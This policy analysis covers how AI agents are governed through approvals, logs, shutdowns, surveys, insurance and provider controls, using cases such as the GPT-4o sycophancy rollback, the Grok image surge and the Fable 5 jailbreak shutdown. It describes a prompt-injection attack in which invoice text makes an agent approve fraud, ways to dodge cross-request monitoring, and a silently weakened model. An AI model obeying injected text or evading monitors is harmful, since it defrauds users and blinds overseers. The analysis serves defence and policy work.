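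A misled approver is harder to guard against. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for $40,000 in the name of a real supplier, with a new account number. The invoice might also contain hidden text instructing the agent to call the new account verified, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent accepts the invoice, drafts the payment and describes it as routine. The employee sees a familiar name and a plausible amount and approves the payment, so the money goes to the fraudster even though every control worked as the bank intended.

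The remedy is to give the approver information that didn't come from the agent. The approval screen can take the account number from the bank's own supplier records and highlight any mismatch, and the employee can phone the supplier on a number already on file. A second AI model could also check the payment, but a copy of the first may miss the same forgery.

Approvers also get tired, so a lower limit can leave the bank less safe. If 15% of the 400 daily payments exceed a $1,000 limit, staff have 60 to check, which takes five hours at five minutes each. If a cautious manager cuts the limit to $200 and 60% of payments then need approval, the checks take 20 hours a day, and employees will probably start approving payments without checking them.

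In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) generalise this trade-off from interviews with 18 senior practitioners, some of them in retail banking and payments. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation should match an agent's authority to the checks that support it. More authority than the checks support creates danger, and less creates needless friction. The interviews can't show how common either problem is, because the interviewees were chosen for variety.

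An approval step also has to hold the payment until a reviewer approves it. Wang points out that some reviews are only advisory, so the action goes ahead while the reviewer is still reading. If the agent runs on a service the provider manages, the bank should use a dummy payment to test whether payments are held for approval, and not rely on the product description. Payment limits don't prevent errors that move no money, such as overlooking a bill or sending one supplier's prices to another.

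### Logs and the off switch

The bank can log every invoice the agent opened, every payment it drafted and every approval. These records don't always show why the agent acted as it did, and the model's written reasoning only partly explains it, as OpenAI found with Astra. The provider may have information the bank lacks, such as which version of the model answered and whether a filter was triggered. Under zero data retention, the bank has to keep its own copies of prompts and answers if it wants to investigate later.

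Wang says such evidence is often scattered across model refusals, software logs, workflow tickets and screenshots. In the $40,000 fraud, the bank would want to know what the invoice said, what the agent told the employee, and what the employee saw on the screen. If those records are in separate systems with no shared reference number, someone has to reconstruct the events by hand.

A bank can suspend an AI agent that pays its suppliers by canceling the agent's credentials for the payment system. This works even if the model doesn't follow instructions or the provider doesn't help. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because copies may keep running on the provider's servers and the bank has to trust the provider to end them. Suspension doesn't recover money already sent, and someone then has to pay the suppliers by hand.

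Many companies seem not to have rehearsed any of this. In a poll of governance professionals by ISACA, an association for IT auditors, 56% couldn't say how fast they would shut down an AI system after an incident, according to intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026). For the payment agent, each day of delay could cost up to $100,000.

### Who should have the last word

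Wang proposes that providers, subject to public rules, decide whether to release dangerous capabilities, and that buyers have the final say on particular actions because they bear the consequences. When an action raises both kinds of risk, the provider and the buyer should both have to agree.

Wang compares the two candidates for final authority on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Provider decides | Buyer decides |
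|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the decision-maker bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement survive a mix of vendors and software? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that stands up to later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
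| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it see dangers in the model early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few AI companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

The payment agent example supports the second row, because the bank can call to check whether a supplier really changed its account.

The scores are Wang's own judgements, and two of the criteria, portability and good records, favour Wang's own scheme. That scheme, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, gives each action a certificate that records whether the rules allowed it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and how it turned out. Wang acknowledges that closeness to the scheme may bias the paper. Without those two criteria the buyer still wins three out of four, so the result doesn't depend on them. But counting criteria is a poor way to decide. If an action might help someone make a pathogen, spotting the danger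 early matters more than everything else in the table, so Wang leaves that check with the provider.

The argument from consequences is weakened because the bank often bears only some of them. The bank loses its own money when the agent pays a fraudster, but if the agent wrongly freezes a customer's account, the customer can't pay the rent. By Wang's reasoning, the customer, or a regulator acting for customers, should then have a say too. In Wang's main cases, which are sharing files with a partner, changing live software and granting someone extra access, the organisation itself bears much of the harm.

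Wang also reads official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada as a move towards shared responsibility. Much of this is voluntary guidance, and Wang sees the EU, which places binding duties on providers, as putting more of the responsibility on them. The frameworks show that governments expect buyers to take responsibility for what their AI does, but they fall short of giving buyers final authority over it.

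In practice, the last word is mostly the right to refuse. The bank can block a payment that the provider's model would otherwise make, but it can't make the model do something the provider has blocked. The bank and the provider therefore already hold separate vetoes, and Wang's proposal would change less than the paper's term "sovereignty" suggests.

The proposal also assumes that buyers can use the authority they have. Wang cites IBM's finding that two-thirds of technology chiefs are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control, and concludes that control should move to the buyer. But buyers seem to have lost much of that control to their own teams. In the same survey, 70% said teams in their business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. A poll of technology companies by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level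 AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Moving authority from providers to buyers wouldn't help an IT department find those projects.

### What companies report doing

IBM ran its survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between January and April 2026, across 19 industries in 33 countries and territories. Of the 2,000 executives, 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to govern it. In the past year, their organisations had an average of 54 incidents with AI agents, meaning harmful or unintended events that a person had to correct. About 17% of these, or roughly nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain.

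In June and July 2026, OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A company with 40 projects would count toward that figure even if only one of them had waited an extra week, and the wait may have been worthwhile.

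AI governance can easily be both too slow and incomplete. A company may spend months reviewing the projects it knows about while staff start others without telling anyone. Delays can also cause these gaps. In OneTrust's survey, a third of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because the approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough.

Companies also skip their own reviews. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) describes a survey, released by EY (2026) in September, of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. 98% had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% said their organisation had bypassed its process to meet a deadline. A company that did this once counts the same as one that does it every month. With 202 respondents, the 47% figure could also be off by about seven points either way, even if EY had picked them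 at random.

In the same survey, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed decisions. The figure counts any problem, from a missing form to a serious security hole, but it suggests that the reviews are more than a formality, at least when companies hold them.

Survey estimates of how well companies govern AI depend heavily on what counts as governance. Nearly all companies in EY's sample have a policy. But when Deloitte asked 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries about agents in particular, only 21% said they had a mature governance model, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Deloitte found that the others lacked controls much like the payment agent's, including live monitoring, an audit trail and clear limits on what needs human approval.

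In December, EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders with Oxford Economics. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports. According to EY, 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that needed someone to step in.

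All of these sponsors sell something that a worried executive might buy. IBM sells AI and consulting, and EY and Deloitte sell advice and audits. OneTrust announced its 2025 survey around the same time as new governance products (Smith, 2025, *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*). This doesn't make the answers false, and the true share may be higher than 47%, because executives have little to gain from admitting that they bypassed their own rules. But the sponsors choose the questions and the headline, and they have little commercial reason to highlight a finding that everything is fine.

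Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, found that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. That figure would include leaders who were fairly confident, but a headline at intelligibberish misstated the result as companies that "would fail".

The surveys are least reliable when they claim that governance saves money. EY's (2026) headline for its December results was that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report greater savings. But that finding rests on only about 105 organisations (6% of 1,754), and a company that manages its agents well probably manages its costs well too. IBM says that organisations which build controls into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and use a much smaller share of their AI budget.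 But IBM selected its strong performers partly for their efficiency, so some of the saving may come from that selection.

Finding out whether a control prevents losses would require comparing similar agents with and without it, using records rather than executives' memories to count errors. A bank could run this comparison by introducing the $2,000 supplier cap in some branches before others.

### Standards and insurance

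Procurement standards give buyers a ready-made list of things to ask for. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. AWS announced a certificate for several of its AI services in late 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025, so some of the companies that banks buy from are now certified. A certificate is evidence that the provider has a working process for managing risk, but it isn't a test of the model, so a certified provider can still sell an agent that makes errors such as paying the wrong supplier.

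IEEE 3119-2025 is a voluntary standard for buying AI. It covers defining the problem, comparing vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring the system afterwards. It is meant mainly for government bodies, but a bank could use most of it unchanged. Buyers can follow it without telling anyone, so its uptake is much harder to measure than the number of ISO certificates. There still seems to be little public evidence of its use.

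Insurers could put more pressure on buyers than a standard does, because they lose money when controls fail. They can ask to see a company's payment limits and shutdown plan before they agree to cover it. But some have begun by moving to exclude AI-related claims instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

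Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so it isn't clear from the wording alone how many companies have lost cover. Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by faulty AI tools.

The bank would need to read several policies to find out whether its loss is covered. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to other people, so the bank would more likely claim the $40,000 fraud on its crime policy. Crime policies often cover less, or nothing, when an employee willingly approved the payment. The approval step that the bank added for safety could therefore make the loss harder to claim.

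## When private controls act faster than legislation

A bank can stop its payment agent in minutes, and a provider can change a model for all its customers within about a day. Legislatures usually need a year or more to pass a law, and companies may not have to comply for years after that. This speed is probably the best argument for relying on private controls, but its value depends on how much of the harm a provider can stop and how urgently it needs a response.

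### What makes a response fast

A response to harmful use takes effect only after detection, decision and rollout. Detection lasts from the first harm until someone who can act learns of it. That person then decides what to do, and engineers put the change into effect. The total delay is the sum of all three stages, so a provider that can change its software in an hour is still slow if its managers take a month to decide. The coverage of a response is the share of the harmful use that the change reaches.

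A provider that logs prompts and answers can detect misuse sooner, because its staff can search the logs for a new trick as soon as they hear of it and see how many customers have tried it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy the company admits has lost it goodwill. Under zero data retention, a provider may have to wait for a victim or researcher to complain.

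Decisions are quick when one person clearly has the authority to act and the change is easy to undo. A manager who can restore the old version the next day can reasonably act on a suspicion. Legislators have more reason to be careful, because repealing a bad law can take as long as passing it did.

Providers can introduce controls quickly when a model runs on their own servers, because a change there applies to every customer's next request and nobody has to install anything. These controls cover the most use when few providers offer a model that is good enough for the harmful task. If three companies host every such model, only those three need to adopt a control. If one of those models is available to download, people who already have it can use it without any of the companies' controls.

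### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI had nearly all these advantages in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response almost day by day:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and finished it on Friday.
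- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching users' feedback and its own data, the company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

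Users had the faulty version of GPT‑4o for about five days, in a milder form for the last two. The rollback was very fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment on the model's encouragement, if anyone did. OpenAI gives no count of people harmed.

The company could act before it understood the fault because the old version still worked. It investigated the cause afterwards, and now suspects that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, combined to weaken the training signal that had limited flattery. One of those changes rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up from users.

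OpenAI could also have avoided the episode. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests, which didn't measure sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision, though its fast response partly made up for the poor check before release.

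OpenAI's account mentions no regulator, and it's hard to see what one could have done in five days. In the Grok case the following January, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, took a week to go from its first message to a formal investigation, which is quick for a regulator.

### xAI limits Grok's image editing

xAI, the company that makes Grok and owns the social network X, took longer to limit its model and covered less of the harm. On 31 December 2025 its head, Elon Musk, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok has a public account on X, and users flooded it with requests to undress real women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate,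 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. Scaling up gives an estimate of more than 23,000 such images, but because the sample contained only 101, the true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

The images were easy to detect because Grok posted them publicly. X took eight days to impose its first limit, which restricted image creation on Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, X announced wider restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

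The delay probably had little to do with engineering. Reuters reporters later gave near-identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined, so other companies already had safeguards that worked. X may also have had less reason to hurry than OpenAI did. On 6 January its head of product posted that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. xAI also had few people assigned to notice such problems. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

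The bigger problem was that X's restrictions covered what Grok's account would post but not Grok's app and website, which still let people make sexual images in private. At first, people didn't need a subscription to do this in the app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

The Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another, often adding that the person pictured hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried their findings, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could be chance. The surge in public images lasted about two weeks, but private use continued for at least two more, and outsiders can't easily count images that nobody posts.

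Regulators were already active when X acted, but they had decided nothing. Ofcom (2026) gives the dates. It contacted X on 5 January, three days before X's first limit, and opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X's wider limit. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator did so on 3 February. Regulators' interest may well have made X act sooner, so it would be wrong to credit the company alone.

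Ofcom warned at the time that such cases typically take months. By October its investigation had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Commission's case was still open in early December.

British law had much the same gap as X's own limits. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can act on images that people share with one another, but it generally can't act on images that a chatbot makes for a single user without searching the internet. Pornographic images are an exception, but for those the Act only requires the service to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

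### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 was faster than either of these, but the company didn't want to shut the model down. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic later classed it as a minor jailbreak.

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Executives from other technology companies also voiced concerns, according to The Decoder, and the White House asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which Anthropic refused to do.

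There was an ultimatum and a round of hurried calls on Friday 12 June, according to a reconstruction Fortune (2026) published a few days later. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things without it. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, without explaining the security concern in any detail.

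Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone that same day. According to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the case was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The models took much longer to come back. Anthropic and the government spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to what Lutnick's letter called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).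 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and the withdrawal didn't require any of them to cooperate, whereas no letter could have recalled the model's weights if they had been published.

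This case is weak evidence that private judgement is fast, though, because Anthropic had decided to keep the model on sale. If the officials were right about the danger, Anthropic would have responded too late or not at all. If the fault was minor, as Anthropic believed, its customers lost access to their best model for 19 days because of it.

The public evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of weaker models, mostly supports Anthropic on the technique itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But she got the report from Anthropic, and officials haven't published whatever else they knew.

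The shutdown was quick partly because it was crude. The new classifier blocked only one technique and left the rest of the model running, but it took more than two weeks to build, test and get approved. OpenAI had faced a milder version of this choice in 2025, when it patched the system prompt in one night and then needed another day to restore the old model.

A shutdown also needs fewer people to agree than a restoration does. One department stopped Fable with a single letter. Before it could return, the heads of several agencies had to approve the changes in turn, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

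A bank whose coding agent ran on Fable would have had to find another model on a Friday evening. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig warned customers to check their rules and contracts before switching. It also told them to look for software that calls the banned models indirectly. Some tools adopt a provider's newest model automatically, so a bank might have been using Fable without having chosen it.

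### How long laws take

The EU's AI Act has moved much more slowly. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on loans or job applications, were to apply from 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these duties. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the AI Act was first proposed. One reason for the delay was that the committee writing the technical standards needed more time, and companies would struggle to comply without them (Data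 Protection Report, 2026).

The EU can move faster when a suitable bill is already in progress. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI tools that undress people in photos, a measure members had fought for, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. Negotiators agreed on the text in May. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. That was 11 months after the surge on X, and it would surely have taken longer if legislators had needed to start a new bill when the scandal broke.

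California was quicker still in getting its first law on frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the process took almost two years if counted from February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

Even when a law is already in force, slow enforcement can leave victims waiting. Before anyone misused Grok, the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under that law had treated Grok as a risk, and asked whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has.

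Government can also act quickly. In the Fable case, officials went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day because the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports and didn't need a new law or a court's permission.

Ofcom has to go to court to block a service, and even a temporary order requires almost as much evidence as a permanent one. In October 2026, its head of online safety wrote to a parliamentary committee that the process doesn't allow particularly speedy action, and suggested letting Ofcom order a company to take interim steps in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

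A regulator with that power could have a hosted model changed nearly as fast as the provider could. The provider would still be better at noticing problems in its own logs and choosing a precise remedy, but the regulator could act when the provider doesn't want to. The power also increases the risk of mistakes, which is why Griffiths asked for limits and safeguards on it. For the same reason, Anthropic, which says governments should be able to block unsafe models, wants a transparent process set out in statute.

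### What speed is worth

A simple model shows how speed and coverage combine. Suppose that people use AI to cause *h* harms a month. A share *c* of this harmful use goes through providers that can stop it, and they do so after *t* months. The rest continues until a law ends all of it after *T* months. The total is then:

total harm = *h*(*ct* + (1 − *c*)*T*)

Suppose 10 harms occur each month. A private response comes after half a month, about as long as X took to impose its wider limits, and a law comes after 24 months, close to the time California took if the count starts with SB 1047.

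| Share under private control | Calculation | Total harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (law alone) | 10 × 24 | 240 |
| 50% | 10 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 24) | 122.5 |
| 90% | 10 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 24) | 28.5 |

With 90% coverage, private controls prevent almost nine-tenths of the harm. Of the 28.5 harms that remain, 24 come from the tenth of use that no provider controls, so making providers faster would help little. Instant responses would prevent another 4.5 harms, while extending coverage from 90% to 92% would prevent more than that. Halving the time until the law takes effect would prevent 12, so legislation is still worthwhile even when private controls are very good.

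The share *c* refers to harmful use and could be quite different from a company's market share. A provider with 90% of all customers might have only half of the fraudsters if fraudsters prefer models with weaker safeguards.

Another assumption in the model is that providers keep their controls in place. Controls that are easy to add are usually easy to remove, and a provider might remove them after a change of manager or a bad quarter. If the providers in the 90% case dropped their controls after a year, users would cause another 108 harms before the law took effect.

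The model overstates the effect of legislation by assuming that a law ends all harm on the day it takes effect. A law that binds only the big providers might never reach the remaining tenth. The model also leaves out the harm from mistakes, such as leaving customers who had done nothing wrong without Fable for 19 days.

### When users go elsewhere

The calculation so far assumes that anyone a provider blocks gives up. In practice, some of them will switch to a model that nobody controls, which is called displacement. If half of the blocked harmful use moves this way, then in the 90% case, 4.5 of the 9 harms that providers stop each month after the first half-month will continue elsewhere. Over the remaining 23.5 months, that adds about 106 harms and raises the total from 28.5 to about 134.

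This is worse than the 122.5 harms that result when controls cover only half of the use and none of the blocked use moves to another model. Each further tenth that moves adds about 21 harms. If all of it moves, the total returns to 240, and the private controls have only changed which model people misuse.

When a provider restricts a tool, how much use moves elsewhere presumably depends on how badly people want the result and how easily they can get it from another source. Hardly anyone would have left ChatGPT for a more flattering chatbot, so OpenAI's rollback probably displaced almost no use. Users whom X blocked could open Grok's own app, but they would have lost the public audience, which may have been much of the appeal.

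Nearly all the misuse that Amazon's technique allowed could have moved to other models. According to Anthropic, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have found the same flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Shutting down Fable made sense only if officials feared that the bypass would lead to something those models couldn't do.

### One irreversible harm

The formula adds up harms as if they were all alike and people could react to the early ones. These assumptions are rough but usable for fraud, where banks and providers learn from the first few cases and society can bear the losses in the meantime. They fit the Grok case less well, since a woman can't take back an image that thousands of people have saved.

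The formula fails altogether for a single catastrophe, such as an attacker using a model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. It measures response time from the first harm, because that is what alerts the provider, but in this case the first harm is all of the harm. A provider that closes the attacker's account within the hour has responded faster than any legislature could, but too late to prevent the harm.

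Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone causes such a catastrophe, or about a 21% chance over 24 months. With 90% coverage and a response after half a month, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.85 months of exposure, which suggests a chance of about 3%. This assumes that providers begin blocking after two weeks, even though nothing has happened yet to prompt them. If they wait for a first case, the chance stays at 21%.

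Controls that are already running can lower this risk. If providers covering 90% of the dangerous use block 99% of attempts from the first day, the chance over two years falls to about 2.6%. If half of the blocked attackers then turn to a model outside the providers' control, it rises to about 12%. Both figures depend on how many attempts the safeguards miss and how many attackers can avoid them, not on response time.

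Speed also matters when there is a warning. Amazon's researchers reported their bypass before anyone was known to have done harm with it, and someone planning a terrible attack might ask a model suspicious questions for months. A provider that reads its logs and acts on them the same day could stop that person, while a legislature almost certainly couldn't. But this works only if the attacker gives some sign beforehand on a system that somebody monitors.

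## How customers, rivals and governments change providers' controls

A provider can spot an attack spread over many requests only if someone records those requests, and many enterprise buyers don't want them recorded. In 2026 this conflict tested whether a provider would keep a control that costs it sales. AI researchers and the US military also pushed for changes that year, with different results.

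### Thirty days of stored prompts

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even for companies that had zero data retention on earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential for catching sophisticated attacks. The company also predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

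Many regulated companies found the models hard to use on these terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company which lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. A bank whose agent pays invoices, for example, would be giving the vendor its suppliers' account details. These companies mostly accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic's staff reading the records, since many work under rules about who may see legal files or unpublished financial information.

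On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests but OpenAI's staff can't read the requests. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
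|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic, for 30 days | On the customer's infrastructure, or (in development) on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read the content | Anthropic's automated systems, and its staff when they review an alert | Automated systems and the customer; OpenAI's staff only if the customer shares it | Automated systems and the customer |

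OpenAI's one exception is for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for its staff to review because the law requires it to report such material.

The two newer designs differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to take action against a customer, while Anthropic leaves the review to the customer's security team. Anthropic's arrangement works well if a thief has stolen the bank's login credentials, because the bank wants to stop the thief and can read the prompts. But if the customer is planning an attack, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, who are presumably easier to trust than anonymous ones, but a respectable company can still employ someone who abuses its access.

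Both newer designs may also catch less than a central store of logs would. Anthropic's analysts can't search for a new trick in records they aren't allowed to read. Automated systems might still compare customers, but that could be harder as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that when customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. An attacker with accounts on both clouds might look like two unrelated customers.

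Much also depends on how far back the automated systems look, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the attacker carries out one every ten days. A 30-day window would cover about three steps at a time, and a 90-day window about nine.

The customer also takes on work that the provider used to do. Anthropic's alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor answers, so someone at the bank has to find the original records and decide whether the alert is one of the few real ones. A large bank already has a security team that sorts alerts, but a smaller company might let them pile up.

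Anthropic took about twelve weeks to start delivering the system. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that the first customers had it. A day later, Pogorelec described a public beta, with support for Microsoft's Foundry service still to come. OpenAI had planned to begin its own rollout in September and publish a technical paper with it.

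In the meantime, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It still checked each request separately, but for those weeks it gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential in August. This is the best evidence in the episode that customers can weaken a control. Anthropic evidently judged that the risk from vetted companies was low enough to accept for a while, or that it would otherwise lose too many sales.

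Competition probably hurried Anthropic, but it wasn't why the company started the work. Anthropic announced its system 13 days after OpenAI announced its own, and must have spent much longer than that designing it with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

These buyers wanted help catching stolen credentials and runaway agents, which threaten the buyers themselves, but they objected to a practice that exposed their data and mainly protected other people from attackers. They were large companies that had chosen to work with Anthropic on the design, so customers who wanted no monitoring may have gone elsewhere without saying so.

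### A limit that customers couldn't see

Anthropic changed another control within about a day of disclosing it. In Fable's system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that AI researchers were angry. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limit visible. It would tell users when a flagged request went to the older Opus 4.8, and it would give companies connecting their own software to the model a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

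A hidden limit has some use as a safeguard. A user who sees each refusal can reword the request until it works, but may never notice a slightly worse answer. But the secrecy also harms honest customers. A research team that gets a poor result when it tests Fable on a coding problem may wrongly conclude that its own method doesn't work.

The complaints led Anthropic to disclose the limit but not to remove it. Anthropic kept it partly because its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing systems and partly, it said, to keep foreign adversaries from catching up in AI. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, had proposed nearly the opposite, that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else have it. That would have required a large sacrifice from Anthropic, while disclosing the limit required little.

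Customers learned of this limit because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. Otherwise, outsiders might have taken months to find it, or missed it entirely. Public pressure therefore works best on providers that publish a lot, and it gives less scrupulous providers a reason to publish less.

### Who pays when a control is missing

Buyers care less about some risks than society does because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such a harm an externality. Suppose a company uses an AI system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, perhaps by helping an attacker into a power grid. The company would bear only $50 million of that damage itself. The expected harm each year is:

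- **to society:** $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million
- **to the buyer:** $50 million ÷ 10,000 = $5,000

A control that removes half of the risk is then worth $500,000 a year to society but only $2,500 to the buyer. If the control costs $100,000 a year, the buyer will turn it down, even though society would gain five times what it costs. Even a careful buyer that knows the odds exactly could make this choice.

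The risk also looks negligible to each buyer, even though it is large in total. If 10,000 companies each use such a system, society should expect about one $10 billion disaster a year, but any one of those companies could probably operate for decades without one.

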